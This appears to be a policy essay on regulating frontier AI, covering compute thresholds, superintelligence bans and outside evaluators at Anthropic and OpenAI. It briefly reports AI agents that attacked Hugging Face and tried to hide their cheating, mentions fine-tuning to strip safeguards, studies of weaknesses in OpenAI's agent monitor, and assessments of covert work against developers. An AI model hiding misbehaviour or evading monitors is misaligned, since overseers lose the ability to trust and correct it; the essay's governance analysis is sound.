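The training compute of the model in the example falls between the EU and California thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the state would not count the model as a frontier model. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the threshold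 to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP.

The firm that rents out the chips can check a developer's advance estimate of training compute against its own records. Outsiders find compute harder to estimate because many developers no longer publish the size of their models or training data. Schwab and colleagues had to rely on third-party estimates when they judged that Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada were below California's threshold.

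### How a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep learning how to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year. If the improvement were exactly threefold, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^26 ÷ 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. A year later it would need 3.7 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold as well as the Californian one.

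The estimate is uncertain. Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which would put the two-year figure between about 4 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. Even the higher figure would be well below California's threshold.

Companies are also using more compute to train models. A company that uses 10^25 FLOP today and quadruples its compute every year will pass 10^26 in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, including some that have become ordinary, while it misses more of the models trained with less compute that can do what once required a frontier budget. Politicians tend to promise both to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability and to cover only the few most advanced models. No single threshold can do both for long, because the first goal requires lowering it each year and the second requires raising it.

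The formula also covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and its parameters change to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes 6 more. If the model in the example produced and trained on 10^13 tokens of attempts, this stage would add 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a law that counted only pretraining would miss over half the total. SB 53 counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold.

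Even a full count of compute is not a reliable measure of capability. Epoch found in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year. OpenAI had apparently gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger round of pretraining. A compute threshold set between the two models would therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, so the finding does not show that compute has stopped mattering.

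Distillation creates a larger gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", which gives the student some of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. By the formula, a student with 2 × 10^10 parameters and 2 × 10^12 tokens of training data needs 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-fortieth of the European threshold, even if its teacher needed 10^26 FLOP. Abilities can spread quickly this way. About four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, university researchers had added similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000.

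Other companies can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further for their own purposes. Fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute used in the original training, and may be enough to remove its safeguards. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. This threshold is sensible for the thousands of firms that adapt models harmlessly, but it also exempts nearly everyone who might adapt them dangerously.

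An American bill, S. 2938, takes the opposite approach. According to the text reproduced by Congress.wiki, it counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer. This could cover someone who strips out safeguards, but a court would have to decide how much modification is substantial, and a small firm could not be sure beforehand whether its changes qualified.

Training compute also excludes the compute used to run the model. Someone who lets a model work on a problem a hundred times longer, or runs a thousand copies together, may get results that no one would have expected from the training figure. The developer might not know that such results are possible when it files its estimate.

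### Testing the model or measuring the company

A capability threshold avoids many of these problems because it is based on the danger itself. It could cover, for example, any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, whatever the model cost to train. A regulator needs a test for each danger and a score at which a model is covered. The rule must also specify how long testers may spend, which tools they may give the model and how much computing it may use on each problem. Without these details, two honest teams could disagree about whether the same model is covered.

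Test results come late because, although a developer can test unfinished versions of a model, reinforcement learning may add a worrying ability in the final weeks of training. By then the model exists, and someone could steal it or use it inside the company. Someone also has to decide which models to test fully, since no regulator could run a full set of tests on every model.

Westover and Sheffield object to Amodei's plan because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. Their objection applies here too, but it has more force against a rule that clears a model after a good test result than against one that restricts it after a bad result. A developer can hardly claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability it has shown in testing, whereas a model that fails a dangerous task may have failed only because the testers asked in the wrong way.

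Rules about what an AI system can do are still uncommon. Among the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues catalogued, nearly four covered what someone does with a system for every one that covered what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". That may be tolerable for a fake image, which a court can order someone to take down, but enforcement would come too late for a model that helps cause an epidemic.

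A threshold based on the developer's size can be applied without knowing anything about the model. SB 53's $500 million test uses the revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, which accountants can calculate before a training run begins. The test spares universities and small firms the paperwork. It also helps with regulating models that are never sold, because once a company is covered, a rule can apply to how it protects and uses everything it builds.

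But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. Under a revenue test, such a company could train a frontier model and face only the lighter duties. The test also takes effect late, because a firm that earns its first $600 million this year doesn't become a large developer until next January. A test based on spending on AI research and computing would catch both firms earlier, though regulators would need to define which costs count as AI research. No revenue or spending test would catch a small company that distils a dangerous ability from someone else's model.

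### A ban defined by its outcome

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, defines its main target by the result it is meant to prevent. Under the sponsors' definition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, a system is superintelligent if its cognitive performance is better than that of humans "across most domains", or if it is capable enough to destroy humanity or take away its power, which includes overthrowing the federal government. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports a maximum sentence of 20 years.

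The wording had changed within three weeks. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had proposed banning systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that people generally use "superintelligence" for AI that goes beyond human-level reasoning. The word "match" would have banned human-level AI too, and a broad range of domains could be far fewer than most domains. The earlier wording could have made a developer's next model illegal if it equalled an ordinary professional at many tasks, while the later wording might not.

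If a prosecutor charged a company under the first alternative, the court would have to decide whether "human" performance means that of a typical adult or of the best specialist in each field. The court would also need a list of domains and a way to count them, because even calculators exceed everyone at arithmetic. If a model beat specialists at 55 tasks out of 100, the defence could call witnesses to say that the list contained too much programming and too little plumbing or childcare. The second alternative is harder to prove directly, because no one can run an experiment to see whether a model could disempower humanity. Expert witnesses would have to infer that ability from lesser ones, such as hacking or persuasion, and they would probably disagree.

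The definition is even harder to apply because the ban covers development, so it has to take effect before the forbidden system exists, when there is no performance to measure. The September summary partly addresses this by extending penalties to anyone who attempts to violate the ban. A prosecutor could then rely on what the company intended. Some AI companies have said openly that they intend to build superintelligence, though they would presumably stop saying so once it could lead to prison. A defendant could also argue that the definition is too vague to enforce, since American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids.

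Some lawyers who share the sponsors' fears have a more practical objection to outcome-based bans. They expect each AI company to ask its own lawyers to find a way around the ban. The company could keep its model just short of "most domains", pick tests on which people still outperform it, or split the forbidden system into several products that each look narrow. It would then comply with the ban's wording while building what the ban was meant to prevent. These lawyers think the law should instead forbid specific conduct that an inspector can check in advance.

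One reply is that governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, not by winning legal arguments, and they back those controls with sanctions and occasionally military strikes. If they took superintelligence as seriously, they could ask technical experts what would reliably prevent it, impose that, and punish companies that exploited the wording. But nuclear controls depend on a scarce material that inspectors can find. The equivalent for AI would be large collections of chips, so people who make this reply end up proposing a cap on the size of training runs, which is a compute threshold and has all the same weaknesses. If superintelligence turned out to need a clever method more than a huge training run, a cap might not prevent it, and at least one supporter of the idea admits to having no advice for that case.

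Another reply is that legal systems differ in how they treat ambiguity, and that an unclear boundary can make companies more cautious, because a developer that cannot tell where the offence begins has a reason to stay well away from it. Ordinary law uses broad standards such as reasonable care with some success. But judges and companies understand reasonable care because courts have applied it in thousands of cases, and there are no earlier cases about superintelligence.

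The bill answers part of the lawyers' objection, because a company that wanted to build superintelligence would face a limit on training operations and a government review long before a court had to define human cognition. The bill would pause work on advanced AI, which, according to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would then write rules, and companies would need a charter from it. Roll Call reports that developers would also have to submit plans before they started building.

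These more workable parts of the bill cover much more than superintelligence. Ten thousand chips at the speed assumed earlier would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days, and Epoch had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025. Casar correctly said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the pause would apply to systems well below the current frontier.

It is also unclear how the bill would treat systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people, modify their own functions, or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials. The difference matters because some existing models may already have these characteristics. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company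 Hugging Face in July 2026, they tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The law would forbid models like those today if a capacity for deception is enough for a ban. Otherwise, the department would have to decide how to respond to the warning sign.

S. 2938 defines superintelligence more narrowly. According to Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site, its definition combines long-term autonomous operation, superhuman performance across domains, and the potential for a system to modify itself to escape human control. Requiring all three would exclude a model that only deceives its testers. A court would still have to decide what "superhuman" means, and a system would be more dangerous by the time it met this definition than when it met a broader one.

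The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, although it had little chance of passing Congress at the time. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Legislators in Britain face similar drafting problems. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a bill against "artificial superintelligence systems" that the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced through a procedure that very rarely produces a law.

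### Using a crude line as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually accept that they measure danger badly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that regulators should use the thresholds to choose which models to examine, and then use better evidence to decide what to do with them. Compute thresholds suit the first task because they are easy to apply and work before training starts.

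Suppose developers train 1,000 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a compute threshold selects 40, including eight of the dangerous ones. Testers can then examine 40 models closely instead of glancing at 1,000, but they will spend time on 32 harmless models and miss two dangerous ones. If developers above the threshold only have to fill in a form and undergo some tests, the 32 mistakes are a modest burden, but if they have to stop work, the law halts 32 harmless projects. The same threshold can therefore be reasonable in a reporting law and hard to justify in a ban. This is the main weakness of using 10^25 operations to trigger the Sanders-Casar pause.

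The two missed models need another solution. The EU treats its threshold as a presumption that can be overturned in either direction. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as its test results, number of users and training data. Officials can therefore cover a distilled model that a compute threshold alone would miss, provided they know it exists.

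How a law combines its tests also affects what it misses. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to a company that passes both the compute test and the revenue test, so the developer of a dangerous model avoids them if the model used too little compute or the company earns too little revenue. A law that covered anyone who passes either test would miss fewer dangerous models, but it would also cover large firms with unremarkable AI and small laboratories with one big training run. Legislators who worry more about catastrophe than about burdening industry will prefer this second design.

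Whichever design lawmakers choose, someone has to be able to change the thresholds. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. South Korea's government can change its threshold by issuing a new decree. In California, the Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature has to enact them. S. 2938 sets its threshold at 10^26 and, according to Congress Docket's summary, lets the Secretary of Energy write an alternative definition that takes effect only if Congress approves it.

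If efficiency improves threefold a year, a compute threshold that waits two years for a legislature to update it will be nine times too high for the capability it was meant to catch. Letting officials act alone would shorten the wait, but an administration friendly to the industry could then raise the threshold until it covered nobody. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting officials lower the threshold or add individual models immediately, while requiring a legislative vote to raise it. Companies would correctly object that this rule makes it easier to extend regulation than to remove it.

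## Outside evaluators and auditors

Once a threshold has identified the models that need close examination, most proposals have people from outside the company examine them. An auditor checks a company's conduct against a written standard. An evaluator investigates a question that may have no agreed standard, such as whether a model would deceive its developer. An embedded evaluator does this work from inside the company.

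Evaluation and auditing are easy to confuse. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on that test. Most outside work on frontier models is therefore evaluation, even if its sponsors call it something else. Its value depends on the evaluators' judgment, so it matters who chose them.

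### Who picks the assessor, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own assessors. Anthropic's main assessor is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Cotra works there, but she was writing for herself. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asked for expertise, including knowledge of how tests go wrong, and for independence. To be independent, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

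METR passes the financial part of that test. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to lose a client. But it also needs access, which only the companies can give, and a company that dislikes a review can choose another evaluator next time. Accenture is a harder case because it agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude, and a firm that earns money from a product has a reason to avoid criticizing it.

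The best evidence on whether such incentives matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), covers 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

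- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the readings soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Implausibly many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was in violation. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The state later adopted random assignment.

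This is unusually strong evidence on which to base an AI rule, because random allocation rules out the possibility that better plants hired better auditors. But the researchers changed everything at once, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. AI audits may also be harder to check. An auditor in Gujarat took a reading from a chimney with a probe, and a second engineer could repeat it the next week, whereas two competent teams might study the same AI model for a month and disagree in good faith.

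Some of the reforms would still transfer. A government could charge every frontier developer a levy and pay assessors from the fund. A second team could check the first team's work by rerunning a sample of its analyses. Random assignment is the hardest to copy, because it needs a large pool of interchangeable assessors. If only four organisations can do the work and only one understands biological risk, a lottery will often assign a biological risk assessment to an organisation without that expertise.

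The Gujarat result also bears on Anthropic's October draft bill, which would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on what the evaluators found. That condition would prohibit paying for a favorable finding, but a fee fixed in advance can still corrupt an audit if the client decides who gets next year's contract.

### The terms at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment staff. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the team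 as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. That encouragement may matter as much as the hardware, since newcomers to a large company rarely know which documents to ask for.

The company is building three tiers of access:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Material for one narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
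| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge in public |
| Third (METR) | Nearly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second tier |

Under the third tier, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions within narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what was withheld. SecureBio, in the first tier, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

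Anthropic reached these terms through negotiation. A few days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared for their trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as the talks progressed. METR could bargain because Anthropic had publicly promised embedded evaluators a month before. It also had more leverage than an assessor with many competitors would have had, because few organisations were credible enough to fill the role.

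### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's best-known finding about Anthropic came three weeks later. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that the work behind the finding was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it. That work also ran on terms less favourable to METR than the programme's, though readers easily mistake the finding for the programme's first product.

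From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. A large contribution from AI would put the company some way towards recursive self-improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff's effort at about two and a half full-time people. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys, and documents about research that models had done on their own. They also held about 15 interviews, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics.

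The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR plotted Anthropic's models on that scale and found that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as the slope before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's documentation for a recent model, Haiku 5.5, had given a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Calculating METR's figure therefore required data from Anthropic.

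The interval understates the uncertainty because it takes METR's method as given. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores implied, which would exaggerate the recent jump, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

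Attributing the change to AI was harder. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called the figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR also thought other causes had probably mattered a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025.

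Employees who used the most capable unreleased model gave a far higher number in informal polls on the company's Slack, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people had answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If a researcher writes code 12 times as fast but then waits a week for an experiment to finish, the project may hardly speed up. METR's interviews suggested that models were mostly assisting people, with some signs that work done entirely by models would soon matter more.

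METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists reasons its estimate may be too high or too low. It may be too high because the index favours tasks that a computer can mark, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, or because causes other than AI may explain more of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, contrast tasks that a computer can mark with "messy" ones, which are harder to define and may not show the same acceleration. The estimate may be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if further automation of research speeds up progress more.

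The report provides good evidence that Anthropic sped up, because several kinds of data agree. The most likely figure is about double. The data don't establish that the speed will double again.

### The part the public cannot check

Whether it doubles again depends on bottlenecks, the scarce inputs that could hold back research however much models help. METR considered four possible bottlenecks: ideas for better algorithms, compute for training, compute for experiments, and data. It saw no evidence that any of them would seriously obstruct progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in the result.

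As thezvi points out, readers can't form their own view because Anthropic redacted this analysis. The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and from the full report of about 100 pages that METR submitted, it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. According to The Indian Express, METR also said that Anthropic had refused a small number of its data requests, and that the public now had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

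McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risk worse. The second argument is serious because a precise account of how a laboratory doubled its pace might spread the hazard, which publishing evidence of a hazard does not do in most fields. Still, both arguments support the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much of the deleted material was dangerous and how much was only valuable to Anthropic, which was weeks from selling shares to the public when it chose to redact.

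An arrangement from earlier in the year shows one way to separate them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the original text and judged the company's redactions against four criteria, including scope. In November, however, METR was the author, and no independent reader assessed what Anthropic had cut from its work. A government office with secure facilities could have done so without publishing anything. thezvi favours a blunter version, in which Congress subpoenas the full report.

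The embedded programme's narrower categories may help, depending on how they are defined. If "model architecture" means the network's design, METR could publish most of what it lost in November. If the company takes it to include anything that would help a rival train a better model, the new right is close to the old one, and the main safeguard would be METR's freedom to complain in public.

Still, the outsiders learned and published things that the company had not told the public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered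 a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

A difference of a tenth in either direction matters because Anthropic treats a large enough acceleration as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the equivalent section of the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. An assessor that feared losing its access would probably have said less on both occasions. But METR could only publish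 its judgments and had no power to make Anthropic act on them.

### Narrower terms at OpenAI

OpenAI tried something like embedded evaluation before Anthropic announced its programme. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each placed one researcher at the company to study the system that monitors its AI agents. Soni and Mehraj of Reuters report that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on site using company devices that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all that affected the safeguards on its live systems, but they had not verified the fixes.

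OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in the Anthropic case, because a detailed account of gaps in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it, perhaps including an AI model that read the account. But the redaction terms were worse, because OpenAI could remove sensitive information and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell how much OpenAI removed, if anything. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

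When OpenAI matched Amodei's September commitment, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced its first agreements, with METR and three other organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI tied the agreements to its White House accord commitments and described the access as "deep".

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
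- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer study planned for early 2027. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

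The last of these is closer to consulting than to scrutiny. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A possible takeover threatens an evaluator's independence differently than a fee does, and a rule about how evaluators are paid would not cover it.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the most fully described, and they show how much the drafting matters. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms resemble the Anthropic agreement, but the two differ on what employees say. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it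 some other way, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because informal remarks are often wrong and an assessor shouldn't publish rumours. But it also gives OpenAI some influence over the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it.

Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that "nobody has access to internal Slack". She thought interviews were important because staff tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that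 assessors can ask to meet people who are not on the approved list.

That reply is a fair defence of a pilot, but it doesn't show that the company kept its promise. An employee can message a colleague without the company's permission and come across a problem outside the scope. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself, in a footnote, called METR's scope "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. thezvi found that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such a check would be the closest thing to an audit for a company without an outside standard. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside work. Even if those dismissals were justified,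 they may make other employees hesitate to talk.

| | METR's speed assessment, Anthropic | METR's embedded team, Anthropic | METR and Redwood pilot, OpenAI | Apollo's assessment, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside staff | About 2.5 full-time | Six | Two | Six |
| Access to people | About 15 interviews | Staff encouraged to share | Some technical staff | Pre-approved staff |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories | Sensitive information | Confidential information |
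| May the assessor disclose removals? | Yes | Yes, and dispute them | No | Yes, and explain their effect |

### Bank examiners and the six-person team

Anthropic repeated Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison supports the idea that outsiders can work in a company for years without stealing its secrets or stopping its business. But it makes the AI arrangement look stronger than it is. American bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and the bank can't redact their reports, choose which examiners come, or end the arrangement when it expires. As Karpf pointed out, a government that can punish the bank backs them.

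One advantage of the AI arrangements over bank supervision is that METR can publish its findings. Bank examiners' reports are secret, so depositors and investors seldom learn what supervisors think of a bank. If supervisors have strong powers but can't publicize what they find, the system depends entirely on their willingness to act, and sometimes they don't. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023.

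Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the comparison with bank examiners to argue that Anthropic's arrangement involved too few people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures based on decades of experience. Six researchers who read everything an employee can read and also design their own tests would spend most of their time keeping up. Krell wanted the team to grow as the models became more capable. Others quoted with him were more pleased, and one security executive called it the best news he had seen all week.

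The record so far supports Krell on workload. METR's speed assessment took about 28 person-weeks to answer one question about one company, and the pilot at OpenAI took six. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, Mother Jones reports. They said the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. When evaluators use AI to check AI, the two systems may also share blind spots, particularly if the company under review supplies the model.

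No auditor reads everything. Accountants test a sample of invoices, and a small team can do the same with a laboratory's records if it controls the sample. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 records of odd behaviour by its models, and five of them reveal a serious problem. A team that reads 200 chosen at random has about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If it reads 600, the chance is about 83 per cent, and six people could read that many in a few months. These figures don't hold if the company chooses the sample or if incidents are missing from the records. For a small team, the right to see the complete list of records and sample from it may help more than extra staff. A rule that limits assessors to approved documents and people prevents them from drawing a random sample.

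Sampling can estimate how often models misbehave, or show whether a company followed its own procedure in the cases examined, but it can't prove that a rare and catastrophic behaviour is absent. A report from six people is good evidence of the problems it describes, but they could easily have missed others.

### When the law requires an audit

Companies agreed to everything described so far, but New York City has required audits of some AI tools since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide hiring or promotion must have it independently audited for bias within the year before using it, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the client still picks and pays the auditor, as in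 Gujarat's old system.

The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and each sex that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool advances 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

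For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer can decide that its managers give other factors more weight than the tool's output, conclude that the law doesn't apply, and publish nothing. Outsiders then can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in violation, a situation Wright and colleagues called null compliance.

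Enforcement relied on complaints, and candidates rarely know enough to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

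Audit rules for frontier AI would avoid part of this trouble. A few developers above a compute threshold are easier to count than every employer in New York, and a company that has announced a new model can't plausibly deny having one. The other weaknesses would remain. A law could define the audit so loosely that a short checklist satisfies it, set no consequence for a bad result, or give enforcement to an office that lacks the skill to tell a good report from a poor one.

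State legislators have begun to write outside review into their AI laws. Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement of the kind that California dropped from the final text of SB 53. The Gujarat trial suggests that the first things to check in any such requirement are who selects the auditor, where the auditor's fee comes from, and whether anyone repeats part of the audit. A ban on owning the developer's shares is easy to draft, but it doesn't address an auditor's wish to be hired again.

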